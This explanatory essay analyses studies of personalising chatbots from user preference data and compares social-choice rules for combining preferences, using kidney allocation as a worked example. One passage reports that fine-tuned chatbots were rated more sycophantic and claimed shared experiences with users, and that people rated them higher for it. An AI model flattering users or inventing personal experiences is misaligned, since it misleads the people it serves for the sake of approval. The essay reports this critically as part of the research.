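| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

The personalised model's average rating was 1.46 points higher than the pooled model's, so about three quarters of the improvement over the base model came from training on other people's preferences. The difference in first choices was of borderline statistical significance, and after the full conversations people did not rank either model first significantly more often than the other.

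A gap this small is roughly what one would expect from the reliability figures, since the embeddings relied on the same six or so conversations per person. Kirk and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so a pooled model can learn to answer each kind of request in the way preferred by the people who make it. If participants returned to subjects they had raised before, the pooled model was already partly personalised.

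The poor result for written descriptions is less informative than it looks. The model that used them gave the shortest responses, and an extra 100 characters raised a response's odds of being someone's first choice by 57 percent. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the model's disadvantage in first choices and rankings was no longer significant. They also used small models and did little to improve the prompts, so today's leading models may use descriptions much better. After the same adjustment, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the base model, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. The embeddings may therefore have captured something besides a preference for long answers.

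Both fine-tuned models received higher ratings, but an AI grader also scored them about half a point higher than the others on a ten-point scale for sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). They also scored 0.6 points higher for acting like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even when the conversations were the same length. After a few minutes, people may thus give high ratings to behaviour that they would regret relying on for months, and a more accurate model of those ratings would not remove the problem.

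### Simulated users and human consistency

Bringing back 530 people is expensive, so many researchers test personalisation on language models that simulate users. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment this way, giving GPT-4o each participant's profile. In one version, the simulated user read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

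Both versions reproduced the models' overall popularity closely, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. But the version that was given the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personalised one. A simulation that gets the broad order right can still miss the small difference that a study of personalisation is designed to measure.

Predictions for individuals were much worse. The simulated user picked the participant's favourite model 40.1 percent of the time after reading the real conversations and 32.3 percent of the time after having its own conversations. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. A more realistic standard than 100 percent is 68.8 percent, which is how often participants ranked first the model they rated highest.

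A predictor's accuracy can exceed this self-consistency, although Kirk and colleagues treat it as a ceiling. Suppose someone would choose one of four models 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. Two of this person's choices would match only 52 percent of the time, but a predictor that always named the favourite would be right 70 percent of the time. The measured figure may also overstate consistency, because participants gave their ratings and rankings in the same session and could remember them.

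Simulated users made some mistakes that people did not. Those that held their own conversations ranked the first model in the list best 44.9 percent of the time and the last one 7.2 percent, although the order was random. People showed only a slight preference for the last position. Simulated users also tended to discuss general policy questions, such as universal basic income, while real participants brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Their conversations were far more alike than those of real people, which is a serious flaw when testing whether a system can adapt to individuals. GPT-4o was an old model by the time the results appeared, and newer models with better training may simulate people more convincingly.

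*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the "room for personalization" in a dataset as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and people's agreement with themselves. We can approximate this gap by assuming that a pooled model learns the majority's verdict.

| | Simulated users with opposite tastes | Five people who judged summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons on which anybody disagreed | 100% | 49% |
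| How often the majority's verdict matched each person's | 51–59% | 81–87% |
| Consistency of each person | 100% | Perhaps 90% |
| Room for personalisation | 41–49 points | 3–9 points |

The simulated users never contradict themselves, and their creators gave them opposing preferences for expertise, detail and style, so personalisation could raise accuracy by nearly half the scale. For the real people the possible gain is small, though the 90 percent is only a plausible upper limit that Dong and colleagues take from research on questionnaires. The gain may also be somewhat larger than the table suggests, because each person's own vote counted towards the majority. When Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on these and other data, performance differed by as much as 36 percent where users strongly disagreed. Some personalised models also did up to 20 percent worse on general tests of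 safety and reasoning.

### Studies that found larger gains

Other studies with real people report more impressive results. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) represented each user by a set of personal weights on a few shared reward functions, which is a kind of user embedding. They learned those functions from simulated users with simple traits, such as liking brief or wordy answers. The system then estimated weights for 28 volunteers from 15 choices each. In another 15 choices each, the volunteers preferred responses adapted to their weights over GPT-4o's ordinary responses 67 percent of the time.

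*FSPO* (2025) reports a similar result for a smaller model that reads a few of the user's choices before answering. The model learned to do this entirely from simulated users. Fifty people preferred its responses to the base model's 68 percent of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate a varied set of good responses 72 percent of the time.

The results of *PRISM-X* look less different on the same scale. By Luce's axiom, removing two of the four models should not change the ratio of first choices between the other two. People would then choose the personalised model over the base model 31.8 / (31.8 + 22.0), or 59 percent, of the time.

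| Study | People | Rival of the personalised model | Personalised model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 28 | GPT-4o's ordinary responses | 67% |
| *FSPO* | 50 | Base model | 68% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 530 | Base model | About 59% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 530 | Pooled model trained on the same preferences | About 53% |

Much of the difference comes from which model each study used for comparison. Neither of the smaller studies showed people a model trained on the same preferences without the personalisation, so we can't tell how much of the 67 or 68 percent came from knowing the individual. A simulated test in *FSPO* suggests that personal information may have contributed the smaller share. In that test, a model trained on preferences without personal examples beat the base model 72.4 percent of the time, and the personalised version beat the base model 82.6 percent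 of the time. About two thirds of the personalised version's gain over 50 percent therefore needed no information about the user.

The choice of material also matters, because a person's own answers have more room to help with the few broad traits Shenfeld and colleagues used, on which people plainly differ, than with the miscellaneous responses in PRISM. Their method can also select the questions whose answers are most informative about a user. In simulations, 15 such questions were as useful as more than 40 random ones. If real users responded the same way, the requirement of 65 conversations would fall considerably. With 28 volunteers, though, the 95 percent interval for their result runs from 57 to 77 percent, so even the gap between 67 and 59 percent could be chance. They also report a gain of 10 to 15 percent over a pooled model on PRISM, but the preferences in that test came from simulated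 users, because the original participants rarely judged the same responses.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, used real choices by 131 visitors to Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena) and 723 PRISM participants. They kept only people with at least five comparisons, requests that seemed likely to divide opinion, and pairs of responses on which five AI judges disagreed. A language model guessed which response each person had preferred. It also wrote a short description of the person from explanations that had correctly predicted some of their other choices.

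For the largest model, examples of a person's earlier choices raised accuracy from 56.7 to 62.0 percent on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4 to 57.8 percent on PRISM. Adding the portrait did not improve accuracy further. These gains are many times larger than 0.13 points, but they are measured against a model that had seen nobody's choices from these datasets. From a few examples, a model can learn both what the individual likes and what users of the site generally like. Giving it a stranger's examples instead would separate these two effects. Testing on disputed pairs is sensible for comparing methods, but it makes the gains larger than they would be over everything people ask a chatbot.

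In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) looked at a method closer to the memory features in commercial chatbots. They had language models extract facts about 50 real users from their conversations and pick the relevant ones, then generated personalised responses to new requests. Human judges found the personalised response no better than a generic one in 54.6 percent of cases, while AI judges gave it inflated scores. The 54.6 percent includes ties as well as losses, so personalisation may still have helped on balance. The human judges were paid annotators, who may have missed things the users would have appreciated.

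The errors began with the facts that language models inferred about users. The models often generalised from thin evidence, for example by concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. They also counted 20 to 40 percent more facts as relevant than people did. Some of these errors are easy to fix. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to flag doubtful facts and had the original model revise them, the share of facts that people accepted rose from 58 percent to over 90 percent in a trial with 250 facts.

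### Asking and observing

If a short record of ratings reveals little about a person, another option is to ask what the person wants. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared learning from people's choices with learning from their written instructions in a study of 267 American adults. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. The AI, Claude Opus 4.5, had to predict the person's choices in 13 new pairs.

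| Information about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Instructions written by the person | 71% |
| Instructions written by an AI from the person's choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

On average, two well-chosen choices were about as useful as the person's instructions. An AI could turn the same choices into better instructions than people did, so Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. Choices worked better for 46 percent of people and instructions for 28 percent, with ties for the rest. People were poor judges of which suited them. Asked to pick one version of the AI to act for them, 56 percent of those for whom it mattered picked the better one, which is not significantly more than half.

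Personal information added 9 points here, far more than in PRISM. Lotteries differ only in their prizes and probabilities, so a person's attitude to risk affects nearly every choice. The new questions also closely resembled the old ones, which probably favoured choices over instructions too. But the comparison again lacks a good pooled model. The AI with no personal information had not seen how the other participants chose, and a model fitted to their answers might have narrowed the gap.

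*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) found that people misjudge their own priorities. In the study, 50 professionals chose in which of two situations they would rather have AI draft an email. They ranked urgency as most important, narrowly ahead of effort, but their choices depended mainly on the effort of writing the email, and urgency had no effect on average. Weights based on what participants said predicted 57.7 percent of choices, equal weights predicted 58.9 percent, and weights based on what they chose predicted 61.3 percent.

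Each set of weights covered the whole group, so the study does not test personal models. An average effect of zero also does not prove that participants were wrong about themselves. If half of them wanted help with urgent emails and the other half preferred to write those themselves, urgency could matter to everybody and still have no effect in the pooled data. Lai and colleagues collected only 15 choices from each person, too few to rule this out with any confidence.

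The way people are asked about their preferences seems to matter as much as whether they are asked. The relative importance that PRISM participants had given to abstract qualities did not predict how much weight they put on length, but their comments on specific conversations did. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Only 7 percent of participants had clearly asked for something shorter and 24 percent for something longer, so Chen and colleagues suggest asking everyone directly about length and other visible features. The abstract priorities were still informative, since people who valued a quality highly gave better ratings to AI models that other participants considered strong on that quality.

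A developer who infers a person's favourite model from signs of attention, instead of asking for a judgement, would often get it wrong. In *PRISM-X*, such signs, including which model a participant wrote to first or wrote to most, matched the participant's stated favourite only about 30 to 39 percent of the time.

People also care where the information comes from. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how useful and comfortable they found six kinds of personalisation, and how much control each gave them. Methods that use what users deliberately provide, such as ratings or stated preferences, averaged 74.2 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from other data averaged 52.5. Participants liked the use of physiological responses and psychological characteristics least. Chat history ranked in between, because people thought it useful but felt it gave them less control. In the PRISM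 predictions, demographic traits made the model worse, and the only clear gain was a small one from comments that users had chosen to write. Developers therefore have little reason to begin with the methods people dislike.

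## From many preferences to one decision

A chatbot can answer each user differently, but a hospital with one kidney to allocate must choose a single patient. Even if it knows exactly how its respondents disagree, it needs a rule for combining their preferences into one decision. Before choosing a rule, it should check that its respondents resemble the people whose preferences are supposed to count.

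### Correcting the sample

In the earlier example, younger respondents chose a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker with probability 0.731, and older respondents with probability 0.450. Younger people made up 80 percent of the sample but only 60 percent of the population, so reweighting the answers to match the population lowered the predicted share choosing the young patient from 0.675 to 0.619.

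This correction makes the result somewhat less precise. Each older respondent now counts twice and each younger one counts 0.75 times, so the result depends more heavily on a few people. With 289 respondents, the corrected figure is about as precise as one from 231 people sampled in the right proportions. If the researcher corrects for several traits at once, some combinations will have hardly any respondents. Researchers usually solve this by predicting each combination's choices with a model that uses shrinkage, then averaging the predictions, weighted by census counts.

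The correction also assumes that the older people in the sample resemble older people outside it. The kidney survey's respondents were Mechanical Turk workers, whom Freedman calls "assuredly not representative of society in general". A 70-year-old who does paid tasks online may think differently from one who doesn't use a computer. If older people in the population would choose the young patient 35 percent of the time, the true share would be 0.579, and adjusting for age would not reveal the error.

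Statistics also can't determine which population the hospital should match. Freedman suggests that doctors, policymakers and participants in the exchange should perhaps count for more than the general public, and that experts should be able to correct the results, because the people in even a representative sample would know little about transplants.

### Rules that disagree

Suppose the sample is right and, as before, 70 percent of the population favour patient A by 1 unit of utility and 30 percent favour patient B by 4. Five reasonable rules for combining these preferences give four different results.

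| Rule | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|
| Highest average utility | B |
| Majority vote | A |
| Best result for the worst-off group | A, with a chance of 80 percent |
| Jury with equal seats for the two groups | B |
| Preferences of one randomly chosen person | A, with a chance of 70 percent |

Average utility takes account of how strongly people feel, so it can protect a minority. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which 90 percent of people prefer the second of two responses by half a unit, while the other 10 percent find the second offensive and prefer the first by 10.5 units. The second response gets 56 percent of the choices, but the first response's average utility is 0.6 units higher.

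Shirali and colleagues also argue that weighted averages are the only rules that choice data can support. Adding a constant to all of one group's utilities changes none of its choices, so a sound rule should give the same answer whatever the constant is. The table applies this test to the split population.

| | Majority's utility for A and B | Minority's utility for A and B | Patient whose less satisfied group has higher utility | Patient with higher average utility |
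|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 1 and 0 | 0 and 4 | Tie | B |
| Add 5 for the majority | 6 and 5 | 0 and 4 | B | B |
| Add 5 for the minority | 1 and 0 | 5 and 9 | A | B |

All three rows describe people who would make the same choices, yet the worst-off rule gives three different answers. Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' utilities together, has the same flaw. Averaging picks B every time because B's average lead is half a unit in all three rows.

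The general proof follows the same idea. If constants don't matter, the ranking of two options can depend only on each group's difference in utility between them. Shirali and colleagues show that, under some mild conditions, the rule must then rank options in the same order as a weighted sum. The rule itself can take another form, such as the cube of the average, which gives the same ranking as the average. The proof doesn't determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues consider equal weight for each person the natural choice, but accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and they describe the choice of rule as a social and policy question.

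### Comparing utilities between people

The proof allows each group's utilities to shift by a constant, but assumes that one unit of utility means the same thing for everyone. Choice data don't guarantee this, because a choice model measures each person's utilities in units of the noise in that person's choices. This is the scale problem again, and it means averaging gives more weight to people who choose more consistently.

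Suppose 60 percent of respondents favour B and 40 percent favour A, and all of them care equally, but the answers of B's supporters are twice as noisy. The model will estimate that A's supporters favour A by 1 unit and B's supporters favour B by 0.5. The average then favours A by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 units, even though B has more supporters. Clayton and colleagues found that some groups answer less consistently than others, so averaging could reduce the influence of whole groups.

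The split population has the same problem. B wins because the minority's lead of 4 units outweighs the majority's lead of 1. If the minority's lead is that large only because it answered more carefully, and would be 2 units on a common scale, A would win. Multiplying one group's utilities and noise by the same constant changes none of its choices, so the argument that rules out the worst-off rule would rule out averaging too.

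Economists have worked out which rules for combining people's preferences remain possible with different kinds of information about those preferences. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) reviews the main results, by Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen, John Harsanyi, Kevin Roberts and others.

| What one can compare between people | Rule that gives a consistent answer |
|---|---|
| Gains and losses in utility | Weighted average |
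| Levels of utility, meaning who is worse off | Worst-off rule |
| Proportional gains from a meaningful zero | Product of utilities |
| Nothing | One person decides |

Harsanyi gave a separate argument for the first row. If individuals and society all follow the standard theory of rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights reflect a comparison between people, but his argument doesn't determine what they should be. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) derives the ability to compare gains from a more basic notion of comparability instead of assuming it.

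The third row deals with differences in scale. In an example from *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026), rescaling one player's utility changes a measure of efficiency based on the sum of utilities but not one based on their product. But using a product requires a zero point for each person, which choices don't provide. One could set it at the option each person likes least, but then adding a terrible option to the list might change the winner. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), which concerns households that sell solar power, accepts this kind of dependence on a reference point to avoid comparisons between households.

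Another approach is to stipulate a common scale for everyone. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) rescales each stakeholder's weights so that their squares add up to 1, then averages them. It mentions that one could instead make the weights add up to 1. This choice can decide who gets an organ. Suppose one person cares only about youth, and another puts weights of 1, 4 and 4 on youth, rare drinking and having no cancer. They compare a 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer with a 70-year-old who rarely drinks and has not had cancer. The first person favours the younger patient by 1 unit on either scale. The second favours the older patient by 1.22 units if the squares add up to 1, but by only 0.78 if the weights do. Averaging therefore selects the older patient on the first scale and the younger patient on the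 second.

A hospital also has to decide which number to add up. Freedman and colleagues' exchange broke ties by adding the pooled scores of the matched patients. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, object that these scores measure how likely a patient is to be chosen, not how much society benefits. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90 percent of the time, that doesn't mean saving the young patient is worth nine times as much.

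The objection matters because it can change which patients are helped. Suppose the exchange can help either one patient with profile 1 and one with profile 8, or two patients with profile 3. The scores add up to 1.003 for the first pair and 0.472 for the second, so the exchange would choose the first pair. If it added utilities instead, which are the logarithms of the same scores, the totals would be −5.89 and −2.88, and it would choose the second. Respondents never compared pairs of patients, so the survey can't show which sum is right.

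### How much influence a minority gets

Even on a common scale, averaging can give a minority less than its share of influence. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study two groups whose members all agree with one another. They rescale each group's weights to the same length and average them in proportion to the groups' sizes, then ask how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. For a minority of 30 percent, their formulas give these results:

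| Comparisons on which the groups disagree | Disagreements that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 17% | 30% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 83% | 13% |

The minority loses most of its influence when the groups have nearly opposite preferences, which is when it has the most at stake. If their preferences are exactly opposite, averaging them gives the majority's answer to every question.

Exaggeration makes this worse. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always report false weights that cancel out the minority's influence. If neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disagreement. The proof assumes that people state their weights directly and know roughly what everyone else will say. A respondent comparing 28 pairs of patients could hardly exaggerate this way, but a group of transplant centres with a stake in the outcome might. Taking the median of each weight would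 give individuals no reason to lie, but in this two-group setting the majority would then win every disagreement even if everybody were honest.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a chatbot for whichever group of users it serves worst. They first sort users into groups by their choices, using a version of the EM algorithm that puts each user entirely in one group, and fit a reward model to each group. Then they repeatedly find the group whose average reward from the chatbot is lowest and adjust the chatbot to raise that group's reward without straying too far from the original model.

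MaxMin training works best when one response can satisfy everybody. In one experiment, 80 percent of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate users with contrasting tastes. When two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72 percent of the majority's choices but only 42 percent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

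Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the trained chatbots with the original one. For one pair of groups, the MaxMin chatbot won 57.5 and 60.0 percent of comparisons, while a chatbot trained with the ten-to-one reward model won 55.1 and 45.1 percent. But the MaxMin chatbot seems to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so a single model trained on equal groups is a fairer comparison. That model won 56.0 and 52.0 percent. Across three pairs of groups, the MaxMin chatbot's advantage over it ranged from 0.8 to 8 points and was usually below 3. The test used only 50 prompts, so most of these differences could easily be due to chance.

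With a kidney, no option satisfies everybody. Suppose we set each group's utility to zero for the patient it likes less. In the split population, the majority gets 1 unit if A receives the kidney, and the minority gets 4 if B does. Choosing either patient for certain leaves one group with nothing. A lottery in which A has an 80 percent chance of receiving the kidney gives the majority 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units on average and the minority 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Any other lottery would leave one group with less.

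The rule ignores the sizes of groups, so the lottery would be the same even if the majority made up 99 percent of the population. It also lets the group that cares less get its way more often, since that group needs more wins to reach the same utility. In the hospital's case, the worst-off group consists of respondents whose opinions have little influence, so the rule does nothing in particular for the patients who are worst off.

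Another problem is that small groups' reward models are inaccurate. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment and found that a minority needed about 20 percent of the data before MaxMin training served it roughly as well as the majority. Their method assumes that every group's weights are a mixture of a few shared patterns, like the low-rank tables described earlier. It learns the patterns from everybody's answers, and uses each group's own answers only to learn that group's mixture. It then trains the chatbot for the worst-off group, as before.

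The table shows how well the resulting chatbots satisfied a simulated minority. A chatbot trained with the minority's true preferences scored 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on maths.

| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews, separate models | Film reviews, shared patterns | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
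| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Shared patterns helped most when the minority was small, but in the maths task separate models did better once the minority made up 15 percent or more. This is the usual trade-off with shrinkage, since borrowing from other people's answers stops helping once a group has enough of its own. Separate models also did better at 1 percent than at 5, so the maths results probably vary a good deal between training runs. The experimental setup favoured sharing, because Mukherjee and colleagues gave the majority and minority a preference in common and told the system which group each person belonged to.

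### Letting the models vote

A vote avoids comparing utilities because it uses only the order in which each person ranks the options. Nobody gains influence by answering consistently or caring intensely. The drawback is that a majority with a mild preference can outvote a minority with a strong one, as happens in the split population.

It would be impractical for people to vote on every decision when an algorithm makes thousands, but models can predict their votes. Noothigattu and colleagues tried this with 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, fitting a separate set of 23 weights to each visitor's answers. A self-driving car could not run 1.3 million models in an emergency, so they averaged the weights in advance. The car would then choose the option with the highest average utility.

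The system therefore makes decisions without holding a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues justify this with a theorem that almost any sensible voting rule would choose the same option. But the theorem applies to votes generated by the averaged model, in which people share the same utilities and differ only by noise. In the split population, averaging and voting choose different patients.

They also tested the shortcut by holding a Borda vote among the individual models in 3,000 simulated dilemmas. The averaged model chose the same winner as the vote 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten, so splits like the one in the example must have been rare among the fitted models. But this doesn't show that the models represented their voters well. Each visitor had given about 14 answers, which can't determine 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten attributes, models fitted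 to 30 answers per person chose the right winner 84.3 percent of the time, and models fitted to 100 answers did so 92.4 percent.

Voting among models makes more sense for a small group of informed people who are willing to answer many questions. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and their models predicted their choices with about 90 percent accuracy.

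With three or more options, the hospital also has to choose a voting rule. Suppose a third of respondents rank three patients A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever patient the hospital chooses, two thirds of respondents prefer another. Arrow proved that a rule based only on rankings must let one person decide everything if it follows unanimous preferences and ranks any two options without regard to the others.

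The Borda count avoids cycles, but its result depends on which options are in the list. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this is a particular problem for chatbots, because language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, and adding copies can change which answer wins. They also note that many developers reduce each set of judgements to the majority's verdict before fitting a reward model. This replaces the Borda count with a rule that ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, so a majority of 51 percent counts as much as one of 99 percent.

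### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose views count. To judge whether a comment is toxic, for example, a developer might reserve half the seats on a jury for women, or several seats for members of the group that the comment discusses. The system picks people with those traits from the training data, predicts how each would judge the comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result.

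In the example of the young heavy drinker, support for the young patient would be (0.731 + 0.450) / 2, or 59 percent, in a jury with equal numbers of younger and older people, compared with 62 percent in the population. In the split population, giving the groups equal seats reduces A's share from 52 to 37 percent, so B wins.

A jury uses traits only to choose people, and doesn't assume that people who share a trait think alike. The jurors come from the training data, so the system can use their earlier answers as well as their traits. But averaging their verdicts brings back the comparison problem, because a juror who uses the ends of the scale has more influence than one who stays near the middle.

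The main advantage is that the developer has to state the jury's composition publicly, so other people can criticise it. An ordinary dataset also gives some groups more weight than others, but usually by accident. The drawback is that a developer who knows how different groups tend to vote can pick a jury to get the desired verdict. A hospital using this method would need to settle the jury's composition before seeing the results.

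### Drawing preferences at random

The hospital could also pick a respondent at random for each decision and follow that person's preferences. A view held by 30 percent of people would then prevail in about 30 percent of disagreements, and nobody would have a reason to lie about their preferences. Feffer and colleagues say this method solves the problems they found in averaging, but they report that economists object to it for leaving "too much to chance". The method also ignores everyone except the person picked for each decision.

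Freedman tested a version of this idea in her simulated kidney exchange, using the normal distribution of weights she had fitted to the survey. Whenever a patient and donor joined the exchange, the computer drew a new set of weights for the pair. These weights did not represent the donor's own views. The computer used them to score every patient to whom that donor could give a kidney, and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Each simulated day, it considered only the sets of swaps that would produce the most transplants and chose the one with the highest total score.

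Freedman compared this method with the pooled scores and with a method that treated all patients equally. She ran each method 50 times, simulating five years of daily matching in every run. To measure success, she ranked the eight patient profiles by the weights attached to each donor and recorded the rank of the profile that received the kidney, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst).

| Method | Median of the average rank | Patients matched |
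|---|---|---|
| Weights drawn at random | 3.24 | About 62% |
| One set of pooled scores | 3.66 | About 62% |
| All patients equal | 4.06 | About 62% |

The drawn weights improved the average rank by 0.42 places over the pooled scores without reducing the number of transplants. They also put patients with unpopular profiles at less of a disadvantage. The pooled scores matched nearly every patient with profile 1, while the drawn weights produced shares of patients matched that were between those of the other two methods.

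However, the measure of success almost guaranteed this result. Freedman ranked each match by the same drawn weights that her method had used to choose it, while the other two methods did not use those weights. A fairer test would rank the matches by newly drawn weights, or by the answers of respondents whose data were not used to fit the model.

The pooled scores would probably do best in such a test. They follow the Borda count, so of any two patients, the one with the higher score is the one whom respondents rank higher on average. For example, the pooled model predicts that 90.7 percent of respondents would choose profile 1 over profile 2. If an exchange always chooses profile 1, its choice matches that of a randomly chosen respondent 90.7 percent of the time. If it instead follows a different random respondent on each occasion, the 
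match rate falls to 0.907² + 0.093², or 83 percent. Drawing at random therefore satisfies people less on average, and the argument for it has to be that it gives minority views some influence.

It may also let mistakes affect the decision. Freedman's formula adds the choice model's random part to every score, so the exchange would sometimes act on a simulated mistake. In the split population, A gets the kidney 70 percent of the time if the hospital follows a random person's settled preference, but only 52 percent of the time if it follows a random person's noisy choice. The hospital should at least leave out the noise, because nobody wants a mistake to determine who gets a kidney.

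Freedman's distribution of weights also does not depend on respondents' traits, so the exchange can't correct for having too few older respondents. It could combine the lottery with the correction at the start of this section if it first drew an age group, in proportion to its share of the population, and then drew weights for that group.

When decisions recur, an algorithm may be able to share influence without a lottery by tracking whose preferences have prevailed so far. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests voting rules for this purpose on data from the Moral Machine. Models of individuals were again too inaccurate, so the voters were models of whole countries. Each test had 100 rounds with 100 options per round. A country's model leaves out the disagreement within that country, and a small country has as many votes as a large one unless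 someone adjusts for population. According to the paper, its results do not show that such models are ready to make real moral decisions.

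## Whether moral disagreement is difference or error, and when traits may be used

The rules in the last section treat people's answers as preferences and are meant to produce an acceptable compromise between them. A hospital could instead treat the answers as opinions about a question that has a right answer, like jurors' opinions about whether a defendant is guilty. Some respondents would then be wrong about who should get the kidney, and combining many answers could reduce error. Freedman and colleagues connect their pooled scores to the tradition of using votes for "statistically estimating an underlying truth".

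### When a majority is likely to be right

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for pooling opinions. His theorem covers a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward 100 percent as the number of voters grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties).

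Suppose three voters are each right 60 percent of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 29 is right | Majority of 289 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 55% | 57% | 71% | 96% |
| 45% | 43% | 29% | 4% |

If voters do slightly worse than chance, as in the last row, a larger group is more reliably wrong. In the kidney survey, the pooled model predicts that 90.7 percent of respondents would choose the light drinker over the heavy one. If that question has a right answer and respondents are equally competent and independent, each respondent's chance of being right is either about 90.7 percent or about 9.3 percent. The majority is therefore almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong. We cannot tell which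 from the survey, because Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters do better than chance and their choices do not test that assumption.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why the other conditions often fail too. Voters who never talk to each other may still share the same evidence and misconceptions, so their errors are correlated. For example, few members of the public would know the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. Suppose common beliefs about illness are accurate on three quarters of questions and misleading on the rest, and each respondent is right 60 percent of the time on the first kind and 40 percent on the second. Each respondent is then right 55 percent of the time overall. If their errors were independent, a majority of 289 would be right about 96 percent of the time. But the majority will nearly always be right on the first kind of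 question and nearly always wrong on the second, so it will be right about 75 percent of the time, and a larger survey would not improve on this.

Adding less competent voters can also make a group's decisions less accurate. If a transplant specialist is right 90 percent of the time and two members of the public are each right 60 percent of the time, a majority of the three is right only 79 percent of the time.

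The theorem also requires everyone to be answering the same question. The encyclopedia gives the example of a presidential election, where it may be unclear whether voters are judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Similarly, one respondent may be judging which patient would benefit most from the kidney, and another which patient most deserves it. The theorem doesn't apply if the question has no right answer.

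### One interaction, several readings

In the earlier example, younger respondents gave a patient's youth a weight of 2.0 and respondents over 60 gave it 0.8, an interaction of −1.2. Suppose there is a right weight, and each group's weight is the right one plus that group's bias:

2.0 = right weight + bias of younger respondents

0.8 = right weight + bias of older respondents

These two equations have three unknowns. Subtracting one from the other shows that the biases differ by 1.2, but it also cancels out the right weight. The table assumes that everyone gives light drinking a weight of 1.0 and that this weight is correct. It shows what each reading then implies for a choice between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker.

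| Reading | Right weight on youth | Bias of younger respondents | Bias of older respondents | Who should get the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger respondents are right | 2.0 | 0 | −1.2 | Young heavy drinker |
| Older respondents are right | 0.8 | +1.2 | 0 | Old light drinker |
| Both are equally biased | 1.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 | Young heavy drinker |
| The groups have different values | None | None | None | Depends on the rule for combining values |

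All four readings predict the same choices, so no amount of choice data could distinguish them. Pooling doesn't solve the problem either, because the average weight is 1.76 if 80 percent of respondents are younger and 1.4 if half are, and the right weight presumably doesn't depend on who took the survey. An average of many estimates approaches the truth only if the estimates are unbiased on average, a condition the encyclopedia calls essential and suspicious.

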